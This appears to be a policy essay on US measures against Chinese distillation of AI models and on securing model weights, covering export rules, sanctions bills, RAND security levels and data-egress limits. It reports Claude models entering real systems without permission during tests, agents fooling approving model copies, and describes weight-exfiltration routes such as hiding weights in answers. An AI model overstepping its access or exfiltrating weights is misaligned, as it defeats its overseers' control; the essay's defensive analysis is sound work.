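The United States loosened and then tightened its controls on Chinese access to chips in 2026. In January the administration made it easier for Chinese commercial buyers to get Nvidia's H200, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Officials had been expected to refuse licences for the chip, but would now judge each application on its merits. In November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips that Chinese companies use without importing them.

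The 132-page November rule aims to stop companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes from training advanced models on American chips in foreign data centres (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences.

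Data centres and chip exporters must also investigate their customers, including the customers' direct and indirect owners. The United States now has a kind of know-your-customer rule for selling computing power to Chinese developers, but not for selling them the outputs of AI models such as Claude.

The chip rule makes it harder for the companies it covers to train models, whether or not they use distillation, but it doesn't restrict any form of copying. The department can apply the rule without settling the disputes about logs and fingerprints, because it only needs to know where a customer or its owner is based.

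For the same reason, a company can't escape the rule by behaving well, so the rule is a poor punishment for distillation. It may even encourage distillation, which partly makes up for a shortage of chips. The government can reasonably defend the rule as chip policy by replying that it wants to limit China's computing power whether or not anyone distils, and that distillers need chips too. The costs also fall on other countries. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones.

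### The Entity List

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence. Two developers were already on it when they were accused of distillation. The department listed SenseTime in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, and Zhipu, now also called Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military.

No Chinese developer had been added to the US Entity List over distillation as of 15 October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). On 24 November the Commerce Department added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, and six companies linked to the data-centre firm Megaspeed, but the reason was the risk that they would divert advanced chips to China, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Officials will normally refuse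 export licences for these companies, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026).

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of several agencies had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) gives the grounds in its title, so this wasn't a decision about distillation either.

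The same month, the Pentagon put Alibaba on a different list, of "Chinese military companies" (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). That list is a basis for limits on what the Pentagon buys, but it doesn't block exports.

#### Would a listing work?

The government could probably list a distiller under existing law. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation is or may become involved in activities against American national security or foreign policy. Just Security argues that the evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax meets this standard. The logs Anthropic describes might well be enough, although the public would probably not see them. A company could therefore lose access to American technology on much weaker evidence than a criminal conviction would require.

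Zhipu's case is a reason to doubt that a listing would stop distillation. Zhipu had been on the Entity List for well over a year when, according to Anthropic and the US agencies, it was collecting answers from American models. But the department had listed Zhipu for its military work, so Zhipu couldn't expect to get off the list by no longer collecting Claude's answers. Nobody has tried telling a distiller what it must do to be removed. Just Security proposes that the government announce such conditions, which could include giving up fake accounts in a way that others can verify.

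Companies can also get around a listing. Just Security cites research by the risk-intelligence firm Kharon, which found that listed Chinese companies had created new subsidiaries within weeks. The Commerce Department wrote a rule extending restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed organisation, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

Just Security would therefore add stronger sanctions in stages if the listed companies didn't change their behaviour. The government would first stop American cloud providers from selling those companies computing power for training, and freeze the assets of proxy resellers and of individuals who took part. It would freeze the developers' own assets only as a last step. IAPS also suggests considering the law the government used against Ding's company and its investors. Just Security is less keen on it because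 a model's answers may not count as trade secrets.

#### Retaliation and research

Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry can't easily get elsewhere. Just Security acknowledges this risk but argues that the United States can reduce it by acting in stages, punishing specific conduct and offering a way to regain good standing. That might make retaliation less likely, but Beijing rejects the accusations and may consider even a small first step unfair. The decision to leave DeepSeek off the list in June suggests that the threat already influences American policy.

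Sanctions could also harm researchers who have nothing to do with distillation. Chinese companies publish many of the models that scientists study, and much of the research on detecting distillation used Alibaba's Qwen. An Entity List entry mainly restricts exports to the company, but if the government froze Alibaba's assets and banned dealings with it, American companies and universities might not know whether they could still use Qwen. Just Security suggests the Treasury could issue general licences, which allow a whole class of activity without individual applications. The government should publish such a licence for openly available models on the day it imposes such sanctions, because universities might otherwise stop using the models while they wait for advice.

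### The two bills in Congress

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the House bill on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The Senate bill has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. Anthropic had addressed its letter about Alibaba to one of them, Tim Scott.

Both bills use the term "model extraction attack". Both would give the government 180 days to assess which foreign organisations had carried out such attacks or run networks of fraudulent accounts, and it would then publish a list of the attackers. The bills differ on what happens after the list is published.

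| | House bill, as introduced | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of agencies votes on whether to add an attacker | The Commerce Department must add every attacker |
| Freezing assets | The president may do it | The president must do it |
| Exception | None needed | The president may waive either penalty in the national interest, after explaining why to Congress |
| Attacks before the first assessment | No vote required | Covered |

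As the last row shows, the House bill as introduced requires a vote only on attacks that take place after the government finishes its first assessment. It would therefore not require a vote on anything that DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba allegedly did in 2026, although the president could still freeze the companies' assets.

Just Security prefers letting the government decide whether to impose sanctions, because a president who can postpone them can use them to bargain. A company that will be sanctioned whatever it does has less reason to cooperate. The argument for the Senate's approach is that presidents often use their discretion to do nothing, as happened with DeepSeek in June. The waiver narrows the difference between the two approaches, but a president would have to justify inaction to Congress in writing.

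#### What counts as an attack

Under both bills, extracting a closed model's capabilities to train another model is an attack if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it gets around access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions
- it uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- it breaks terms of service that forbid training other models on the answers

The government may infer that someone wanted the answers for training based on the volume and timing of requests, their focus on particular skills, the coordinated use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on the same kinds of clues, each of which can have an innocent explanation. Neither bill specifies how confident the government must be. The Senate bill also doesn't give companies a way to see the evidence or challenge being on the public list.

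The third condition makes the definition very broad. Suppose a university in Canada pays for Claude under its own name, trains a small model on the answers and publishes the results. If Anthropic's terms forbid this, it would count as a model extraction attack. Both bills apply to any foreign organisation, not only Chinese ones. If the government identified the university in its assessment, the Senate bill would require the government to put the university on the Entity List and freeze its American assets unless the president intervened. The government probably wouldn't pursue such a case, but researchers shouldn't have to depend on that.

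AI companies would also gain unusual power, because they could change their terms of service at any time and turn a permitted use into an offence that leads to federal sanctions. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports similar proposals to limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, and protect open-source development and safety research.

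The bill's supporters respond that the threat is urgent. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that distillation lets China get around controls on chips. Even if that is right, Congress would lose little by adopting the narrower definition, which would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI describe because those campaigns allegedly involved thousands of fraudulent accounts.

#### Where the bills stand

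In June, Huizenga offered an amendment to attach his bill to the defence bill that Congress passes almost every year (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Offering an amendment doesn't make it part of a bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, but the final negotiated text wasn't released until 8 December (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), so there was no final bill on 5 December. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass Huizenga's bill.

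### Bans on government use

The United States has banned some government use of Chinese models. Section 1532 of the defence act for 2026 restricts the use of DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, in Defense Department contracts. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* notes that the department can grant waivers only for research, national-security analysis or mission-critical work. The act also bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

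These bans protect the government from a model it doesn't trust. They don't depend on whether DeepSeek copied anything, and they probably don't affect its decisions about distillation, since the Pentagon was unlikely to be an important customer. A model with published weights can run on a government computer with no connection to China, which is a fair objection to the bans. But its developer could have trained it to behave badly in particular situations, and current tests can't reliably rule this out. That risk is a good enough reason for caution in military and intelligence work, but a weaker reason to stop a public university from using the model.

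### What Washington and Beijing have said to each other

The two governments have discussed distillation at least twice. The State Department sent Beijing a formal message in April, and talks in Chengdu in July produced no concrete Chinese commitment.

President Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. At the September meeting, they agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

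Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and to continue the trade truce, and that they discussed superintelligence without defining it.

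Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the summit didn't resolve the disputes over chips and export controls. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip restrictions to test relations. None of these reports mentions an agreement on distillation, and the two governments have no publicly known shared definition of illicit copying.

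The two governments may be closer to agreement than their statements suggest. The first two conditions in the American bills describe conduct similar to the fraud and evasion that China's unfair-competition law already prohibits. The two sides disagree mainly about the third, which would cover a company that had only broken a provider's terms. If Washington dropped that condition, they could start by addressing stolen API keys, stolen payment cards and false identities, and leave open whether a company may train on answers it has paid for under its own name.

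Such an agreement would be harder to enforce than to write. Chinese regulators could reasonably ask for evidence before punishing Alibaba, and Anthropic would be reluctant to give them its logs. A neutral examiner could inspect the logs instead. The two governments could try this first in a case against a proxy reseller that pays with stolen cards, because neither government has an obvious reason to protect such a business.

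## What would it take to keep model weights safe?

To prevent a capable state from stealing its model weights, a company would have to disconnect the systems that store them from the internet, give very few people access and run the weights on hardware it can trust. No leading AI company is known to have done all of this. The most detailed plan for doing so has a target date of 2028 or 2029. People who agree about the danger still disagree about how much speed, openness and foreign talent to give up for this protection.

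### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in, and sorts attackers into five classes by money, people and skill. Each security level (SL) describes the protection that would probably stop one class of attacker.

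| Level | Attacker it should stop | Upper size of the operation | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access controls, multi-factor login, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals trying easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Fewer people with access, software that resists copying, an insider-threat programme |
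| SL4 | Leading state groups in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, data limits enforced by hardware, weights encrypted in use |
| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone |

Whether protecting weights from a state takes SL4 or SL5 security depends on how much that state wants them. RAND says the most capable countries can run more than 100 standard operations a year but give only a handful top priority. A model that could help its owner break into other countries' networks might well be a top-priority target.

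RAND also asks for more independent layers of defence at each level, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 10% chance of getting through each layer, two layers would cut the chance to 1% and four to 0.01%. This works only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account controls all four, an attacker only has to compromise that account. Strong defences in one area also do not make up for a gap in another, since an attacker can steal a poorly guarded second copy of the weights however well the first is protected.

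RAND offers its lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a standard a company can pass. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An SL3 rating is therefore an informed estimate. Nobody has tested what SL5 requires, and RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach that level.

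### Standards since 2024

The main follow-up work comes from a task force on SL5. It has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), first released in March, sets out 43 controls in 10 families and builds on the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, because a company that wants to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start arranging them years ahead.

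The standard requires companies to keep the machines that handle weights in enclaves isolated even from the rest of their secure network. Some problems with it are still unsolved. If data could move between sites only on physical media, a company might be unable to train one model across several data centres, which the largest models may require. It's also unclear whether chips that meet the requirements will be on sale in time.

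In July, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the scale to research know-how, listing 44 ways of taking it and defining five separate levels for protecting it. Know-how is harder to contain than weights because people can pass on some insights in a short conversation or by letting someone see a screen, which even perfect protection of the weights file would not prevent.

Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advises companies on everyday controls in 18 areas. Governments have asked for less than SL4. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. The accompanying 2025 code of practice calls for companies to plan for insiders and for outsiders who don't work for a state, which is close to SL3. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish how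 they secure unreleased weights but sets no minimum level of security for them.

### Who and what can reach the weights

Every person, laptop and program that can read the weights is a possible way in, so the simplest protection is to have fewer of them. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a leader of the SL5 task force said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Some of RAND's experts said a company can't secure its weights without aggressively reducing the number of people with access, for example to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or impractical.

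RAND suggests easing the conflict by giving researchers access to the weights only through software that lets them run an experiment or fine-tune the model and returns the result, but has no command for copying the file. Only the few people who maintain the software could then copy the weights, even if hundreds of others used them.

A single employee may be bribed, blackmailed or careless, so requiring two people to approve access to the weights forces an attacker to win over or deceive a second person. In a 2023 proposal, Anthropic described a version in which nobody has permanent access, and an engineer must ask a colleague for temporary access and give a reason. The weak point is the colleague, who may approve dozens of requests a week and stop reading them.

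AI agents make weights harder to protect because an agent that writes code inside a company can have an employee's permissions. If a second copy of the same model approves the agent's requests, a trick that fools one may fool both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission during security tests, after a mistake in an outside test environment gave them internet access. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, but they are a good reason to give agents no more access than a new employee would get and to have a person approve any action involving the weights.

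### Keeping weights encrypted in use

Companies already encrypt weights on disk and in transit. To run a model, though, an ordinary machine decrypts the weights into its memory, where an intruder or administrator who controls the machine can read them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. It works roughly as follows:

1. The chip produces a signed report of which hardware and software it is running.
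2. A separate server compares the report with a list of approved combinations.
3. If they match, the server sends the decryption key to that chip alone.
4. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's administrator can't read.

A thief who copied the encrypted file would also need an approved chip and authorization from the server. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though they considered it unready for production in mid-2024. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a more recent attempt by the company OPAQUE. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it can test the checking procedure but not whether the chips would withstand an attack. Confidential computing also can't protect the weights if the approved software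 or the chip itself has a flaw that leaks them.

### Suppliers, staff and outside testers

An attacker who can't break into an AI company may be able to break into a business it trusts. At SL3, RAND wants a company to monitor its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. A case from 2026 shows why this monitoring should cover contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few workers at data-labelling vendors used a flaw to obtain an API key and reached models they weren't supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic's own monitoring didn't catch them, and the route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped the company off. Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes. The workers took no weights.

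Staff vetting is meant to keep out people who join in order to steal, while continued monitoring covers employees who later decide to steal or come under pressure to do so. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to wall off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs monitoring its own staff. RAND's SL4 goes further by including occasional tests of employees' integrity and checks on investors who could influence the company.

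Outside testing is meant to find mistakes a company can't see itself. RAND recommends using an elite external team with a large budget and access to the company's designs and code, and having it also play the part of a dishonest employee. Outsiders with less access can also be effective. A three-person firm broke into OpenAI in September (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). Testers learn exactly where a company is weak, so it has to vet them as carefully as its own staff.

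### Limiting outgoing data

Weights files are enormous, and a company can use this against a thief by restricting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is

time = size in bits / bits per second.

Transferring one terabyte of model weights takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

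A thief can first shrink the file by rounding the weights, as someone did with Mistral's leaked model, but the copy will be somewhat worse. Ordinary compression, the kind used for documents, saves little because trained weights look almost random.

| Copy | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 megabits | At 1 megabit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |
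| Rounded to four bits | 0.5 terabytes | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| Rounded to two bits | 0.25 terabytes | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |

Two bits per weight usually does noticeable damage, though a thief with enough chips could repair some of it by further training.

Serving customers is a bigger difficulty, because the model has to send out answers. Suppose a data centre produces 100,000 tokens of text per second, at about four bytes each. That is 3.2 megabits per second, so a limit of 1 megabit per second would cut off most customers. A limit of 4 megabits per second would leave 0.8 spare, enough for a thief to take the full terabyte in about 116 days. At night, when customers might send half as many requests, the spare capacity would triple. Images make the problem worse, because a one-megabyte image uses as much capacity as 250,000 tokens.

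A careful thief would hide the weights inside the model's answers. If 1% of the 3.2 megabits sent per second were stolen data, copying the terabyte would take almost eight years. The company can push a thief towards such low rates by rerunning a sample of requests and checking that the model would plausibly have given the answers that were sent.

The calculation can fail in two ways. If ten data centres each hold a copy of the weights and each allow 1 megabit per second, a thief with access to all ten can take a tenth from each and finish in nine days. A network limit also doesn't stop someone on site from copying the weights to a memory card, which can hold a terabyte, and carrying it out.

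RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Both can be right about different machines, because a strict limit is practical where a company only stores or trains a model, but much less so where it serves millions of people. A limit also only delays a theft, and 93 days would help little if a company took as long to notice as Google, which needed 19 months to discover what Linwei Ding had copied.

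### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, activated in May 2025, includes two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. According to Faisal, it doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about). RAND expects SL3 to stop insiders and SL4 to stop most state operations, so the standard falls short of SL4 and may not fully reach SL3.

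Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists the company's next goals. By April 2026 it had started two "moonshot" security projects because, as Anthropic (2026) explains, it may one day be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. Another security goal is due by July 2027. The company's scaling policy calls such items "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and Anthropic will grade itself on them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. The complaint also applies to security, since a company can miss a public goal without having to stop anything.

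Anthropic redacts the public version of its roadmap partly to avoid informing attackers, but gives the full version to every full-time employee. This helps staff hold the company to its goals, but it also means that anyone hired full-time under a false identity could read the full roadmap, including its plan to prevent such hires.

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to the storage for its research weights needs approval from more than one person, and that its research systems can send data only to approved addresses. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires security controls for models with "High" capability. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified controls that are good enough. This is a firmer promise than Anthropic's goals, although OpenAI decides for itself when a model has reached that level.

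Google DeepMind comes closest to using RAND's scale directly. The 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommend about SL2 for models that could greatly help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Google has said that its own adoption may depend on what other developers do. SL2 looks low for a model that is good at hacking, because a foreign intelligence service would want such a model.

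Outsiders have checked very little of this. Anthropic says the assessments that put it and OpenAI at or just below SL3 came from people without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Large AI companies commonly hold general security certificates, but these test whether a company follows its stated procedures, not whether it could stop an attack by a state. Anthropic also says that a trust that oversees it has been able to request outside reviews of its risk reports since April. Such reviews would be valuable even if the company is entirely honest, because it can miss its own failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic had to disclose a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its misuse filters.

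Anthropic took a more costly step on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Developers save many copies of the weights during training, so it makes sense to add new controls before training starts. Six weeks is enough to remove unnecessary access or install monitoring, but not to build an isolated data centre, and the delay does not by itself protect models Anthropic has already trained. It is still better evidence of the company's intentions than a roadmap, because it costs money.

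### Speed and openness against secrecy

Security slows research because an engineer who has to request access, wait for a colleague and work through restricted software runs fewer experiments. At Meta, according to Constantin, even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to enter the building where the company's superintelligence lab works. Researchers in such a lab can't casually ask outsiders for help, and academics who study the inner workings of models may not get in at all.

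How much this matters depends on the size of the slowdown, and nobody has published a figure for it. If stricter controls cut a company's research speed by 5%, it would lose about 18 days of progress a year, which seems worth accepting to keep a lead of several months over its rivals. At 25%, it would lose three months a year, and a company might reasonably fear that the delay would use up the lead it was trying to protect from theft. RAND found the most disagreement about measures of this kind, which experts expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

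Secrecy can also protect a company from its critics, because employees who aren't allowed to discuss their work find it harder to warn anyone about a dangerous model or weak security. A company can avoid this by exempting reports to regulators and its own board from its confidentiality rules, with almost no loss of protection against foreign spies.

### Vetting and foreign talent

Excluding people from China would probably do more harm than good, even though it would be the simplest way to screen for Chinese spies. According to the think tank MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned one in the United States. American law also generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, with some exceptions for national security.

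Nationality is also a poor test because people who apply under false identities can claim whichever nationality attracts the least attention. Verifying applicants' identities would catch more of these people and apply equally to everyone.

The question is harder at SL5, where RAND's benchmark includes protection equivalent to that for top-secret information. The US government gives top-secret clearances almost exclusively to citizens. If a company adopted the same rule for all its researchers, it would lose a large part of its staff. Limiting how many people can copy the weights is also the best way to keep foreign talent. If only 20 or 30 people could copy them, the company could vet that group very thoroughly and let the other researchers work through restricted software.

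### Government help and government control

RAND expects companies to need help from the national-security community to reach SL5. Intelligence agencies know how foreign states attack and can warn a company about a particular operation. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't solve the problem. The economic reason is that a company pays the full cost of protecting a dangerous model, but if a thief uses the model to attack hospitals, other people suffer most of the damage.

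In 2023 Anthropic proposed that AI companies cooperate with the government as banks and other critical infrastructure companies do. That would help with sharing warnings, but RAND concludes that the requirements for those sectors aren't enough to protect against states. It cites the US intelligence community's assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate critical infrastructure.

Others want the government to be in charge. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to, Faisal reports. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each with its own required safeguards, and station independent examiners inside the companies. The proposal is based on bank and nuclear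 supervision. Examiners could check the companies' promises because they could see the access lists and logs that the public can't.

However, inspections would give more people inside access, and a file describing every company's defences would be an attractive target for thieves. Even American intelligence agencies have lost some of their most sensitive hacking tools. A government that controls who may approach the weights might also use that control to get privileged access to the models. The government could reduce both risks by letting examiners inspect systems on site without taking copies, and by putting any right to use the models into a separate law. With those limits, required inspections seem better than the present arrangement, in which the public learns about companies' security from anonymous sources.

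### Does it matter while open models are close behind?

Stealing a model's weights gains a thief little if a comparable model will soon be free to download. The researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best model with published weights was about three months behind the best public closed model. By that estimate, SL5 is an expensive way to protect a very short lead. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so security at Anthropic cannot restrict what people do with an open-weight model such as Kimi.

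But the lead is longer for cyberattacks, at six to seven months according to the research group Epoch AI. A few months can matter a great deal there, because defenders use that time to repair the flaws that the best models find. The comparison also covers only public models, and companies keep stronger ones for internal use. A thief who reached those would gain more than three months, and one with lasting access could keep up by taking each new model as it appeared.

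Stolen weights would also undo the defences against distillation, which protect a model's answers on the API and work only while the weights are private. Someone with Claude's weights could generate as many full reasoning traces as their chips allowed, read the probability of every token and train a student model on both, without leaving a request in Anthropic's logs.

The strictest protection is therefore most useful for new and unreleased models, and becomes less useful as open models catch up. A company could keep its latest weights in an isolated facility that serves few users, then move them to ordinary data centres once comparable models are public. This is commercially difficult because customers pay the most for a model when it is new, which is also when thieves would most want it.
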